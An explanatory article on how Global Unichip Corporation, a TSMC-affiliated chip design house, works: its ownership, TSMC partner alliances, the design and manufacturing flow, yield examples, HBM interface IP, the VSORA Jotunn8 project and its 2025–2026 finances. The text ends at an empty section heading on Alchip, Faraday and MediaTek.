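# Global Unichip Corporation: how a TSMC-affiliated chip design house works

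## What GUC is, and when a company needs a design house to reach TSMC

Global Unichip Corporation (GUC) is a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for other firms and arranges their manufacture. It is based in Hsinchu and trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. Its largest shareholder is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker. TSMC is also GUC's "sole foundry supplier", according to *Global UniChip Corp*, a profile on TSMC's website. Customers come to GUC for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one customer or one use, such as an AI accelerator for a data centre or a controller for a solid-state drive.

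### Who does what in making a chip

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. TSMC pioneered the business in 1987, and its growth helped fabless companies emerge, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design and sell chips but own no factories. A system company, such as a carmaker or cloud provider, sells equipment or services and wants its own chip for them. A design house does some or all of a customer's chip design for a fee and often manages manufacturing too.

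Finished wafers still need cutting, packaging and testing. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor do much of this work. For the most demanding chips, TSMC does part of the packaging itself, using methods such as CoWoS. CoWoS joins several dies in one package, often with stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

TSMC designs and sells no chips under its own name because it has promised since its founding never to compete with its customers, as it explains in its annual report for 2025. Customers give a foundry their layouts and production forecasts months before launch. A foundry with rival products could learn from that material, and in a shortage it would be tempted to serve its own products first. TSMC made chips for 534 customers in 2025, many of which compete with one another, and all of them have to trust TSMC with their plans.

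The policy leaves customers to supply a finished layout that obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. A company with a good idea for a chip but no layout engineers cannot do this itself, so it can hire a design house to produce the layout.

### From independent firm to TSMC affiliate

GUC started in 1998 as an independent design company. TSMC bought into it five years later by setting up a subsidiary, Ya Hsin Technology, and merging it into GUC, which gave TSMC 52% of GUC's shares. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission had to review the deal because TSMC then held 61.5% of the island's foundry production. The commission cleared the purchase in January 2003 as a merger between firms at different stages of production, noting that Taiwan had about 150 chip design companies and that the market was not hard to enter. TSMC was also following its Taiwanese rival United Microelectronics, which had already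 invested in the design house Faraday, as Design & Reuse's *Benefits for TSMC gaining operational control of Global UniChip Corp* (2003) reported.

GUC listed its shares in November 2006. It had mostly sold design work, but in 2011 it turned towards a full-service ASIC business, in which it takes responsibility for a chip from specification to tested parts.

TSMC no longer holds a majority of GUC's shares. On 23 March 2026 it held 46.7 million shares, or 34.84%, according to GUC's meeting handbook, *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026). In May the shareholders elected a board of nine. GUC's *Year 2026 Annual General Shareholders' Meeting Resolution* (2026) lists four of them as TSMC representatives and five as independent directors. The TSMC representatives include Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, and L.C. Lu, a TSMC vice president who has led the group that works with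 outside design partners. Another representative, Sean Tai, signed GUC's 2025 business report as a GUC manager.

TSMC has considerable influence for a minority holder. Shareholders with about 80% of GUC's stock took part in the May meeting, so TSMC held roughly 44% of the votes present if its stake hadn't changed since March. Under GUC's articles, an ordinary resolution passes with a simple majority of those votes. TSMC therefore can't pass one alone, but it needs only a little support from other shareholders. On the board, its representatives can't outvote the five independent directors if those five vote together.

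TSMC's filing to US regulators for 2024 does not show whether its stake in GUC gives GUC any privilege as a buyer of wafers. The filing describes capacity arrangements with two other affiliates, the chipmakers Vanguard and SSMC, from which TSMC buys wafers. For GUC, it lists TSMC's share purchase, GUC's stock listing, the current holding and the year's sales to GUC, but mentions no reserved capacity or special prices. Those sales came to NT$14.1 billion (US$430 million), equal to more than half of GUC's revenue that year but only 0.5% of TSMC's.

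### TSMC's partner programmes

TSMC deals with design companies through its Open Innovation Platform (OIP), which it launched in 2008. The platform is a network of outside firms that prepare their tools, circuits and services for TSMC's processes before customers need them. Nenni (2025), in *Exploring TSMC’s OIP Ecosystem Benefits*, put the number of partners at more than 100. When TSMC announced the newest of its alliances, 3DFabric, it counted six in all. Two of them, for design software and for cloud computing, serve chip designers as a whole. GUC belongs to the other four:

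- **IP Alliance:** firms that license IP blocks, which are pre-designed, reusable pieces of circuitry. GUC's include the circuits that connect a processor to HBM.
- **Design Center Alliance:** firms that sell design work.
- **Value Chain Alliance (VCA):** firms that take a customer's chip through to production.
- **3DFabric Alliance:** firms that support chips built from several dies in one package.

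Members of TSMC's Design Center Alliance sell engineering. TSMC describes their services as running "from RTL to chips", RTL being the code in which engineers describe a chip's logic. The customer can then take the layout to TSMC on its own account and find its own packaging and testing. A member of the Value Chain Alliance (VCA) can handle those later steps too. TSMC says its VCA members cover IP development, back-end design, wafer manufacturing, assembly and testing, so the customer can sign one contract and receive finished chips, an arrangement known as turnkey. A firm can belong to both alliances. IC-Link, the chip-services arm of the Belgian research institute imec, joined the Design Center Alliance in 2007 and the VCA in 2009, according to Digital Engineering 24/7.

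The VCA has seven members in late 2026: Alchip, ASICLAND, Avnet, GUC, ICC, imec and Toppan. Older documents call the programme the Value Chain *Aggregator*. Alchip, a Taiwanese design house and GUC's closest rival, still used that name when it joined 3DFabric, and the web address of TSMC's VCA page still contains the word.

### Choosing a route

A company can get a chip made at TSMC in three main ways. It can open its own account and run its own supply chain, hire a VCA member such as GUC or Alchip, or go to a large chip company that has a custom-design business. The best known of these large companies are Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. The table gives typical terms, but contracts vary widely, and TSMC states no minimum order on its VCA page.

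| | Own account at TSMC | VCA member | Large custom-chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff the customer needs** | Everyone from architects to test and supply-chain engineers; often hundreds for a leading-edge chip | Architects and usually a logic team; a few dozen people can be enough | Architects, plus engineers able to supervise a powerful supplier |
| **Volume** | Enough to keep that team busy on one chip after another | Modest runs upwards | Usually very large programmes |
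| **Money** | All design, software, mask, packaging and test costs, paid directly | A one-time engineering charge, then a price per chip | A one-time charge, then a price per chip, often with large purchase commitments |
| **Who owns the design** | The customer, apart from licensed IP blocks | The customer owns its logic; the design house keeps its own IP blocks and often controls the layout and the TSMC order | The customer owns its architecture; the vendor keeps its IP blocks and often the physical design |

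System companies can also go to TSMC directly, and TSMC counts them, along with fabless companies, among its customers for high-performance chips. A company that does so needs staff or contractors for the work a design house would otherwise handle, and GUC's list of services gives a fair idea of what that includes. Besides layout, TSMC credits GUC with package and substrate design, heat and mechanical simulation, test engineering, reliability engineering and supply-chain management. A company with its own account has to hire for all of these or contract them out separately. In return, it pays no intermediary's margin, deals with TSMC directly, and can move its design between packaging firms as it likes.

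A company can roughly judge whether to use GUC by comparing GUC's gross profit on its orders with the cost of hiring its own engineers. GUC's gross profit was 24.8% of revenue in 2025. At that margin, a customer that buys US$40 million of chips a year gives GUC about US$10 million in gross profit, enough to pay about 50 engineers US$200,000 each. If the customer could replace GUC's work with fewer engineers than that, and had enough new chips planned to keep them busy, it should consider working directly with TSMC. If it plans one chip every three years, it would be paying most of those engineers while they waited for work. The 24.8% margin is an average over design fees and chip sales, so the margin on a given project may be much higher or lower.

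This is why the design-house route suits start-ups and system companies making their first chip. TSMC similarly presents the VCA as a way to reach a broader range of customers, naming system companies, ASIC companies and start-ups. A start-up ordering a few hundred wafers is a very small account for TSMC, while a design house combines the orders of many customers and knows whom to call when there is a problem with a batch of wafers. The benefit of combining orders is limited, since all of GUC's customers together made up that 0.5% of TSMC's revenue.

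A turnkey contract makes the customer dependent on the design house. The design house normally places the orders, and the layout contains IP blocks that it owns. A customer that wants to leave after the first generation may own only the logic and have to pay for the physical design again. Before signing, the customer should settle what rights it will have if the two part ways, particularly who may use the masks and layout files.

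Large vendors can offer circuitry they have already proved in their own products at very high volume, which most design houses cannot match. Broadcom and Marvell, for example, sell networking chips containing fast data links, which are among the hardest parts of an AI processor to get right. Google has developed several generations of its TPU, the AI processor in its data centres, with Broadcom. These vendors also buy far more from TSMC than GUC does, which should help when capacity is short. But they need to expect very large chip orders before committing hundreds of engineers to a project, so a start-up with an uncertain forecast is unlikely to get their attention. The customer is also more closely tied to the vendor, because more of the finished chip belongs to the vendor.

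A customer can also mix these arrangements. For example, a company with good supply-chain staff but too few layout engineers can keep its own TSMC account and hire a Design Center member only for layout. A company may well start with a design house and take over more of the work with each chip generation.

### Does GUC have access that its rivals lack?

GUC's main selling point against other design houses is its closeness to TSMC. GUC's profile on TSMC's website calls TSMC its "closest partner in advanced process and packaging technologies" and credits the relationship with helping GUC overcome manufacturing problems. A customer could easily take this to mean that GUC sees new processes sooner, or gets wafers when other design houses do not.

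TSMC's membership lists count against the strong version of that claim. The VCA includes six firms besides GUC. For advanced packaging, where early information is most valuable, TSMC's *3DFabric Alliance* page lists Alchip, GUC and IC-Link by imec as design-service members, and Alchip was a founding member. Alchip has not been shut out of the newest manufacturing generations, or nodes, either. It told investors to expect growth from 3nm production programmes starting in the second quarter of 2026. It also drew 83% of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing and AI, the market where preferential treatment for GUC ought to have hurt it.

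TSMC also has good reason to treat GUC's competitors fairly. It sells wafers whether a project comes through GUC or Alchip. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which compete with GUC for custom-chip projects, are TSMC customers too. If TSMC favoured GUC, it would come close to breaking the promise its business depends on, not to compete with its customers, to help a company of which it owns about a third.

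GUC completed a design flow for N2P, a version of TSMC's 2nm process, in the second quarter of 2025 and had a working 2nm test chip in the third. It also describes itself as a leader in adopting TSMC's technology for putting optical links inside the chip package. These are signs of competence and heavy investment, but they do not show that TSMC gave GUC access before other design houses, because neither company publishes when each design house received the design files for a new process.

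GUC probably still has some advantage. Its engineers have worked only with TSMC's processes for many years, and a senior TSMC manager responsible for design partners sits on its board. These ties can get technical questions answered faster, and they may help more in a crisis than one would expect from a membership list. A customer choosing between GUC and Alchip can test how much these ties matter by asking both companies for measured silicon results for the IP blocks it needs on its intended node, and for a written commitment on wafer and packaging capacity.

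## From specification to tested chips

A customer that chooses GUC must decide how much of the design to hand over. GUC's brochure shows four entry points: a written specification, a gate-level netlist, a finished layout and a set of masks. GUC also accepts RTL, according to Abachy's supplier directory entry, *Global Unichip Corp GUC*. A netlist, which software generates from the RTL, lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The finished layout gives the exact shapes on every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII file format.

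| The customer hands over | The customer has already done | GUC still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Decided what the chip must do, how fast and at what power | Architecture, RTL, verification and everything below |
| RTL | Designed and verified the logic | Synthesis, test circuitry and everything below |
| Gate-level netlist | Turned the logic into gates | Layout, sign-off checks and everything below |
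| Finished layout | Completed the design | Arrange masks, wafers, packaging and testing |

A customer that brings masks leaves GUC only the manufacturing to manage.

A customer that brings only a specification needs the fewest engineers but is also the least able to check GUC's work. A customer with its own logic team may prefer to hand over a netlist, because a netlist with hundreds of millions of gates reveals much less about the design than readable RTL does. However, GUC can't fix every slow signal path by moving or enlarging gates. If the logic itself is too long, the customer has to rewrite the RTL and send a new netlist. Each round trip can take weeks, so the two companies should exchange trial netlists well before the final one.

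### Choosing the node and IP blocks

The customer and GUC choose the process node early because most of the physical design depends on it. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per operation, but the design work and masks cost more. The choice also depends on which IP blocks are available. Interfaces to memory or to other dies contain analogue circuits that engineers design for one process, so a 3nm block will not work in a 2nm chip. If a block the customer needs isn't available on a node yet, the customer must wait, pay for its development or choose another node.

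Alex Huang, GUC's general manager for Europe, estimated in an interview that about 60% of GUC's sales came from chips at 16nm and below, and half of that from 6nm and below (Stroh, 2024, *ASIC design with direct access to TSMC*). Huang also said that GUC uses Vanguard, the TSMC affiliate, for specialised processes such as high-voltage ones. TSMC is GUC's only foundry for advanced chips, but it apparently doesn't make all of GUC's chips. For processor cores, GUC typically works with Arm designs or the open RISC-V standard.

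### Designing and checking the logic

Engineers write the RTL, then look for mistakes before the chip is built by simulating its behaviour and using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a piece of logic meets a stated requirement. Synopsys' *What is ASIC Design?* adds "coverage closure", the point at which the tests have exercised all aspects of the design. The customer does this work unless it came to Global Unichip with only a specification. The usual failure is a bug in a rare combination of events that no test tried, and it may not show until the first chips come back. Full coverage also does not protect against errors in the specification.

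### Turning the logic into a layout

GUC usually does the work from this point. Synthesis software translates the RTL into gates from a library for the chosen TSMC process. GUC's engineers also add circuits for testing the finished chip. Scan chains connect the chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern and read the result. Self-test circuits check the memories and can replace faulty parts with spares.

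Floorplanning fixes the positions of the large blocks. The HBM interfaces, for example, go along the edges of the die that face the memory. Placement software then positions the individual gates, and engineers build a network that delivers the clock signal to all the registers at nearly the same moment. Routing software then draws the wires. A poor floorplan often shows at this stage, when more wires need to pass through one area than the software can fit.

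The most common problem is signals that miss their timing limits. In a chip running at 2 GHz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to leave one register, pass through the gates and wires and settle at the next. Analysis software checks the design under many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation and lists every path that takes too long. Engineers shorten wires, use faster gates or split the logic into more steps. If hundreds of paths still fail near the planned tape-out, the customer has to accept a lower clock speed or a delay. Signals can also arrive too early and overwrite data that the next register has not yet captured, which is more dangerous because slowing the clock does not fix it.

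The design must also meet its power-delivery targets. When many circuits switch at once, the voltage sags along the chip's supply wires, and gates in the affected area slow down. AI processors are especially prone to this because their large arrays of identical arithmetic units start work together. To reduce the sag, GUC's engineers add supply wires and capacitors, or spread out the activity.

Physical sign-off comes last. One check compares every shape in the layout with TSMC's manufacturing rules, and another confirms that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist. GUC runs both with rule files from TSMC. Errors found at this stage are inexpensive to fix because no chips have been made yet.

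### Tape-out, masks and prototypes

At tape-out, GUC releases the layout to TSMC, which makes the masks and then the first wafers. For a small chip, the customer can first share a multi-project wafer with other customers and split the cost of one mask set. imec, another member of TSMC's VCA, offers this service, and its *ASIC development* describes it as a way to make "a handful of prototypes" cheaply. Each participant gets few chips and must fit the foundry's schedule. The method suits test chips and IP blocks much better than large AI processors, which can fill the reticle, the area of about 858 mm² that a lithography machine prints at once. A processor of that size leaves no room for other designs and needs its own full mask set from the start.

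Customers most fear a bug found after tape-out. Engineers discover it when they power up the first chips and some function gives wrong results or works only at a lower speed. Sometimes software can work around the fault. If not, engineers may be able to fix it by changing only the wiring, which lets them reuse the masks for the transistor layers. If the transistors must change too, the chip needs a new mask set. TSMC does not publish mask prices, but outside estimates for a full set at 5nm and below are well above US$10 million. The customer also loses months while TSMC makes new wafers.

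GUC's test chips give some idea of the time from tape-out to proven silicon. GUC taped out its 3nm HBM4 interface in the first quarter of 2025 and proved it in silicon a year later, according to GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Handbook* (2026). A 3nm interface for connecting dies took longer, from November 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. These periods include manufacture and measurement, but a customer's product also has to pass qualification before volume production.

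Figures for whole projects are harder to find. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, called the nine-month development of OpenAI's first chip "ultra-fast". OpenAI's partner on that chip was Broadcom, which has far more resources than GUC. A start-up making its first large processor should plan for much longer.

### Wafer test and yield

Before the wafer is cut, TSMC or an OSAT touches each die with fine needles and runs test patterns that GUC has prepared. This produces a map of good and bad dies, which gives the first sign of low yield and often helps explain it. Randomly scattered failures suggest ordinary defects, while a ring of bad dies near the edge points to a manufacturing problem. If dies all over the wafer fail the same test, the design itself may have too little margin.

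Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, which is one reason designers split a processor into several smaller dies, or chiplets. The following example is illustrative and doesn't use TSMC data. For a wafer of diameter *d* and dies of area *S*, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies without any defect is:

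Y = e^(−D × S)

The results assume a 300mm wafer and 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The yield formula uses areas of 8 cm² and 4 cm².

| | One 800 mm² die per processor | Two 400 mm² dies per processor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 64.8 | 143.4 |
| Share without a defect | 44.9% | 67.0% |
| Good dies | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| Good processors, before packaging losses | about 29 | about 48 |

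Splitting the processor gives about 65% more good processors from each wafer, and most of the gain comes from wafer test. If the manufacturer paired the small dies without testing them, both dies would be good in 45% of pairs (0.67 × 0.67), the same share as for the large die, and the wafer would give about 32 processors. Testing lets the manufacturer throw away a bad 400 mm² die without also wasting a good one.

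The real gain is smaller than in the example, because the two dies need extra circuits to communicate. If these circuits add 5% to each die's area, the number of good processors falls from 48 to about 45. Many AI processors also include spare arithmetic units, so a large die with one defect may still be usable, which reduces the gain further.

### Packaging, final test and qualification

An OSAT can package an ordinary chip, but a processor with HBM needs something like CoWoS. In one version, CoWoS-S, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer then goes onto a package substrate, a step that an OSAT may perform. GUC designs the package and the interposer, and simulates how signals will travel through the interposer.

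Wafer test can miss faults because its probe needles can't reproduce all the conditions in the finished package. If a bad processor die gets through, TSMC joins it to good HBM, which is rarely practical to remove intact. The fault appears at final test, after the customer or GUC has paid for the memory, the interposer and the assembly. It can therefore make sense to spend more on wafer test for these products than for a cheap chip in an ordinary package.

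At final test, the OSAT checks each packaged chip at its intended speed and temperature. Some chips also go through system-level test, where they run real software on a board. GUC's engineers develop the tests and analyse the failures. For reliability qualification, a laboratory then stresses samples with heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes. One standard test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A solder joint may crack or a circuit may drift out of specification, and the fix may require changing the package or even the layout.

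After qualification, the customer approves volume production. GUC then orders wafers from TSMC, books packaging and testing, and ships finished parts. It also monitors the yield of each batch, because some batches of a qualified product can still be bad.

### Why GUC's interface blocks matter

AI processors can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. HBM helps by providing a very wide connection over a very short distance, but the processor needs a controller and a PHY to use it. The controller decides the order of reads and writes, and the PHY contains the circuits that send and receive the electrical signals. GUC designs both. It also offers connections between dies using either UCIe, an industry standard, or GLink, its own design.

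The newest example is a 2nm interface for HBM4E that GUC announced on 22 September 2026. It runs at 16 gigabits per second (Gbps) per data pin, according to Design & Reuse's *GUC Announces 2nm 16 Gbps HBM4E IP*. The HBM4 interface has 2,048 pins, twice as many as the previous generation, according to DIGITIMES. At 16 Gbps per pin, that comes to about 4.1 terabytes per second for each memory stack. Design Solutions' *Rambus launches HBM4E* gives the same figure for a competing controller. GUC's 3nm HBM4 block reaches 12 Gbps per pin, or about 3.1 terabytes per second.

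Connections between dies need similar speed because space along a die's edge is limited. GUC's fastest UCIe block carries 21 terabits per second per millimetre of edge, counting both directions, according to Design & Reuse's *GUC Announces Tape-out of UCIe 64G IP on TSMC N3P Technology* (2026). Ten millimetres of edge would carry about 26 terabytes per second, which exceeds the combined bandwidth of six HBM4E stacks.

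Test needles cannot reach these connections after packaging, so GUC builds in monitoring circuits from proteanTecs that measure link quality during testing and later in use. GUC also designs the interposer wiring for its HBM blocks, so one company is responsible if the link between processor and memory fails. A customer that buys the PHY, controller and interposer from three different suppliers could spend weeks finding out whose part is at fault.

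GUC calls its HBM4E block "design-ready" and says customers have adopted it in AI chips. The block has taped out, but its 16 Gbps speed comes from timing analysis at sign-off. GUC uses "silicon-proven" only for its 3nm HBM4 block, which it showed working with a partner's memory in April 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *GUC Announces 3nm 12 Gbps HBM4 PHY and Controller* (2026). GUC had scheduled the HBM4E tape-out for the first half of 2026, so if the 2nm block takes a year to prove, as the 3nm one did, measured results should come in the first half of 2027. Until then, customers who use it are taking more risk than "ready" suggests. GUC's record with the earlier HBM3E blocks is reassuring, though, since they ran 15% above the specified speed in customers' production chips.

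### VSORA's Jotunn8

Jotunn8 is a data-centre processor for inference, which means running trained AI models. Its designer, the French company VSORA, was founded in 2015 and originally worked on chips for vehicles. VSORA designed the architecture and gave GUC a netlist. It also used Cadence software to simulate the whole system, including the interposer and power supply.

GUC did the physical design and managed manufacturing. It supplied the HBM3E controller and PHY, which run at 8.4 Gbps per pin, and the GLink connections between the dies, which run at 17.2 Gbps, according to DIGITIMES's *VSORA and GUC Partner on Jotunn8 Datacenter AI Inference Processor*. GUC also helped divide the processor into chiplets, a decision one might expect a customer to make before handing over a netlist. In a project this complex, the hand-over evidently doesn't completely separate the two companies' work.

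TSMC makes the dies on its 5nm process. The package uses CoWoS-S with an interposer of roughly 2,500 mm², three times the size of the reticle. It holds 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, and VSORA puts the processor's computing power at 3,200 teraflops, according to DataCentreNews UK. Choosing 5nm over the newer 3nm was probably sensible for a company with limited money. Peddie's *Vsora shifts from vehicles to data center AI inferencing* put VSORA's total funding at about US$66 million, and even one new mask set would have taken a substantial share of that.

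Most of that money arrived in 2025, when VSORA raised US$46 million and was aiming for silicon the same year, as Evertiq's *VSORA raises 46M to bring powerful AI inference chip to market* (2025) reported. On 27 October 2025 the company announced that Jotunn8 was "now in production", according to Design & Reuse's *VSORA Launches Europe’s Most Powerful AI Inference Chip* (2025). However, GUC's announcement in November was about the tape-out. "Production" therefore most likely meant that TSMC had started on the first wafers, since a chip that has only just taped out still has to be tested and qualified.

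By May 2026 GUC was exhibiting Jotunn8 at TSMC's technology symposium in Europe. DIGITIMES's *GUC showcases VSORA Jotunn8 AI processor at TSMC Europe Symposium* quotes VSORA's chief executive, Khaled Maalej, as saying that GUC had helped turn the architecture into "a high-performance silicon solution". The announcement includes no shipment figures or names of data centres using the chip. Cadence describes Jotunn8 as "heading into deployment" and says that VSORA is already developing its next chips on more advanced nodes.

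## How GUC is paid, and who carries the risk

GUC charges for a project in two stages. The customer first pays for non-recurring engineering (NRE), a one-time charge for design work, masks and prototypes. The customer also pays licence fees for GUC's IP blocks, which GUC now reports with NRE. Turnkey revenue comes later, when the customer buys finished chips. A project such as Jotunn8 can bring in NRE for a year or more before much turnkey revenue, which may never come if the customer's product fails.

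A design house normally bills NRE in instalments, at milestones such as the final netlist and tape-out, and books the revenue as the work advances. It books turnkey revenue only when the customer takes control of the chips, so wafers can sit in GUC's inventory for months before they produce any revenue. Deloitte, which audits GUC, checked the timing of turnkey revenue in the 2025 accounts against shipping documents and contract terms.

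After the customer has paid the NRE, it has its prototypes and normally a licence to use GUC's IP blocks in that one chip, so using the same HBM interface in its next chip means another fee. The masks stay at TSMC, though the contract may give the customer some rights to them. The turnkey price covers the chips and doesn't give the customer any further rights to the design.

### A worked project

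In this illustrative example, which does not use GUC's prices, a customer pays US$40 million of NRE, on which GUC earns a 35% gross margin. The customer then buys chips at US$500 each, on which GUC earns 15%. It buys 200,000 chips if the product succeeds and only 20,000 if it does not.

| | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| NRE revenue | US$40m | US$40m |
| Turnkey revenue | US$100m | US$10m |
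| Gross profit on NRE | US$14m | US$14m |
| Gross profit on turnkey | US$15m | US$1.5m |
| Total gross profit | US$29m | US$15.5m |
| Blended gross margin | 20.7% | 31% |

In the successful case, turnkey makes up 71% of revenue but only 52% of gross profit. When the product flops, GUC's margin rises by ten percentage points, but its gross profit falls by almost half. An investor who looked only at the margin would think the failed project was the better one. It is safer to look first at gross profit in dollars, and then at whether NRE is growing, since later chip sales come from today's design projects.

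GUC's own accounts show the same effect. In the second quarter of 2025, its revenue fell 13% from the previous quarter while its gross margin rose from 28.1% to 33.3%, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Turnkey revenue had dropped 29% and NRE had risen 47%. Gross profit barely changed, at about NT$2 billion in both quarters. For 2025 as a whole, revenue grew 36% to NT$34.1 billion, but gross profit rose only 4% because the gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8%. GUC attributed the lower margin to a larger share of turnkey work.

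### Results in 2026

GUC has since grown much faster. GUC (2026) reported October sales of NT$8,433 million, of which 82% was turnkey and 18% NRE and IP. Sales for the first ten months were NT$52,532 million, up 106.4% from a year earlier.

| | Revenue (NT$ billion) | NRE and IP share | Gross margin | Gross profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 34.1 | 25% | 24.8% | 8.5 |
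| Q1 2026 | 11.4 | 14% | 27.2% | 3.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 13.9 | 17% | 21.5% | 3.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 18.8 | 11% | 20.6% | 3.9 |

Net income for the first nine months was NT$5.5 billion, up 110%, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Profit has therefore kept pace with sales this year, unlike in 2025.

The mix of NRE and turnkey doesn't fully explain the margins in the table. The share of high-margin NRE rose between the first quarter (Quartr, *Global Unichip (3443) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, 2026) and the second (Quartr, *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, 2026). That should have raised the gross margin, but it fell by almost six points, and gross profit fell slightly despite 21% more revenue. GUC must have earned a lower margin on its chips, its design work or both. The most likely reason is that it shipped more of a low-margin product, perhaps for a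 large order on which the customer had negotiated a low price.

GUC's income statement gives a single gross margin for the whole business. If the margins on NRE and turnkey work had each stayed constant through 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, the accounts would imply about 40% on NRE and 20% on turnkey. Both figures are rough estimates, given the quarterly swings.

Monthly figures are even less reliable. NRE made up 25% of sales in December 2025, while GUC (2026) reported that NRE and IP together made up 13% in January. In the third quarter of 2026, NRE and IP revenue was NT$2.1 billion, down 27% from a year earlier, but October alone brought in about NT$1.5 billion, so the drop may not mean that GUC was winning fewer new designs. Several weak quarters in a row would be a better reason to worry about chip sales in 2028.

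Cloud products brought in 83% of GUC's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Edge AI, meaning AI chips in devices outside data centres, accounted for about 10% and cars for 4%. In GUC's 2025 business report, the "cloud" category also included cryptocurrency chips, whose sales can collapse when coin prices fall.

Sales of 3nm products rose from NT$3.3 billion to NT$22.6 billion, just over half of all revenue. That rise accounted for 86% of the total increase in revenue. Sales of products at 16nm and older nodes also grew, by 43% to NT$9.7 billion. The United States is the most likely source of the growth. Quartr credited US demand for part of GUC's growth in early 2025, and US export rules limit what Chinese customers can order at 3nm.

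### Who the large customers are

GUC hasn't named the customers behind its 3nm growth. VSORA, which GUC has named as a customer, cannot be one of them, because VSORA's Jotunn8 is a 5nm chip and its total funding is a small fraction of GUC's nine-month cloud revenue, which exceeded US$1.1 billion.

Press reports have linked GUC to Google's Axion, an Arm-based server processor. That would fit the figures, since a cloud provider can buy 3nm processors in very large numbers. In its business report, GUC praises Google's TPU and says it has "benefited from this wave" by helping customers with CoWoS and physical design, but it does not call Google a customer there. GUC also says it taped out two designs for an unnamed "key customer" in mid-2025, one at 3nm and one at 5nm, to be stacked on top of each other. These may also belong to a large cloud company, but the report does not link them to 2026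 sales.

A few customers probably account for most of the growth. Deloitte chose sales of goods to "specific customers" as the only key audit matter in GUC's 2025 accounts because those customers may adjust their demand. GUC says it has taken more than 600 projects into production, but most of them cannot add much to its revenue now if a single node supplies half of it. International accounting rules require a company to disclose the revenue from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total, though not the customer's name, so readers can track this risk in the notes to GUC's annual accounts.

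### Who bears which risk

Design houses keep their customer contracts confidential, so the middle column of the table below gives the usual industry arrangement, which a customer with strong bargaining power can change. The last column gives the evidence from GUC's accounts.

| Risk | Who usually bears it (inferred) | What GUC discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed silicon | The customer, if its logic is wrong; GUC at least repeats its own work if its layout or IP block is wrong | No breakdown of repair costs |
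| Low yield | GUC, if it sells good chips at a fixed price; the customer, if it pays per wafer | One gross margin for the whole company |
| Cancelled orders | The customer, up to the cancellation fee; GUC for the rest | NT$10.1 billion of inventory at the end of 2025 |
| Wafer prepayments | The customer, as far as it has paid GUC in advance | NT$2.1 billion prepaid to suppliers; NT$7.3 billion received from customers |
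| Scarce capacity | Both: the customer launches late and GUC books revenue late | No figures for reserved capacity |

When a chip fails, disputes are usually about who was at fault. The cost of new masks is large but known. A customer that reaches the market six months late may lose much more, and design houses rarely agree to pay for lost sales. The contract should state who determines the cause of a failure and who pays for the second mask set.

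Low yield can quickly use up a turnkey margin. In the worked project, GUC sells each chip for US$500 and spends US$425 on it. Suppose the processor dies make up half of that cost. If only 60% of the dies work instead of 67%, the silicon in each good chip costs about US$25 more, and GUC's gross profit per chip drops from US$75 to about US$50. A design house that is unsure of the yield will therefore ask for a higher price or want to charge by the wafer until production stabilizes.

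Cancellation is more dangerous for a custom chip than for a standard one because no other customer can use the chip. The customer usually owes a fee for wafers already in production, but GUC can collect only if the customer has the money. In 2024 GUC set aside NT$146 million for bills it expected to go unpaid, and in 2025 it reversed the whole amount. The change from a charge in 2024 to a credit in 2025 accounts for more than half of the growth in operating income, which makes 2025 look better than it was.

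GUC took on much more of the financing risk during 2025. At the end of 2024, its inventory and supplier prepayments totaled NT$8.4 billion, and customer advances more than covered them. A year later, the total had risen to NT$12.3 billion, while advances had fallen to NT$7.3 billion. The difference of NT$4.9 billion equaled 38% of GUC's equity, although supplier credit covered much of it. GUC's operations used NT$1.1 billion in cash in 2025, despite record profit, after generating NT$6.2 billion in 2024. Much of the inventory was probably for chips that GUC delivered in 2026, when its turnkey sales rose sharply, but if a large customer had cancelled in January, GUC could have been left with the chips.

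A capacity shortage is harder for either side to insure against. GUC can supply only as many chips as its allocation of TSMC wafers and CoWoS slots allows, and an AI processor also needs HBM from a memory maker. A capacity commitment from GUC is therefore worth much less to the customer if it is based only on a forecast and not on a commitment from TSMC. Quartr mentions new long-term supply agreements in connection with GUC's third-quarter 2025 results. Such agreements can secure capacity, but they often oblige the buyer to pay even when demand falls.

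### Dependence on TSMC

TSMC is by far GUC's largest supplier. In 2024, its sales to GUC equaled 83% of GUC's cost of revenue. If TSMC raises its wafer prices, GUC has no second source it can threaten to switch to. It has to pass the increase on to customers, or absorb it where it has already promised a fixed price.

TSMC owns about 35% of GUC, which gives it a reason to keep GUC healthy, but not to sell it cheap wafers. If TSMC charges GUC an extra NT$100 and GUC can't pass it on, TSMC gains NT$100 in revenue and loses only about NT$35, before tax, through its share of GUC's profit. GUC's other shareholders depend on the independent directors to watch the dealings between the two companies.

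The customer shares this dependence on TSMC. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's Taiwanese factories would stop most of GUC's deliveries, and moving a finished design to Samsung or Intel would mean redoing the physical design with different IP blocks. A customer would have the same problem if it used Alchip or had its own TSMC account.

### Alchip, Faraday and the MediaTek talk

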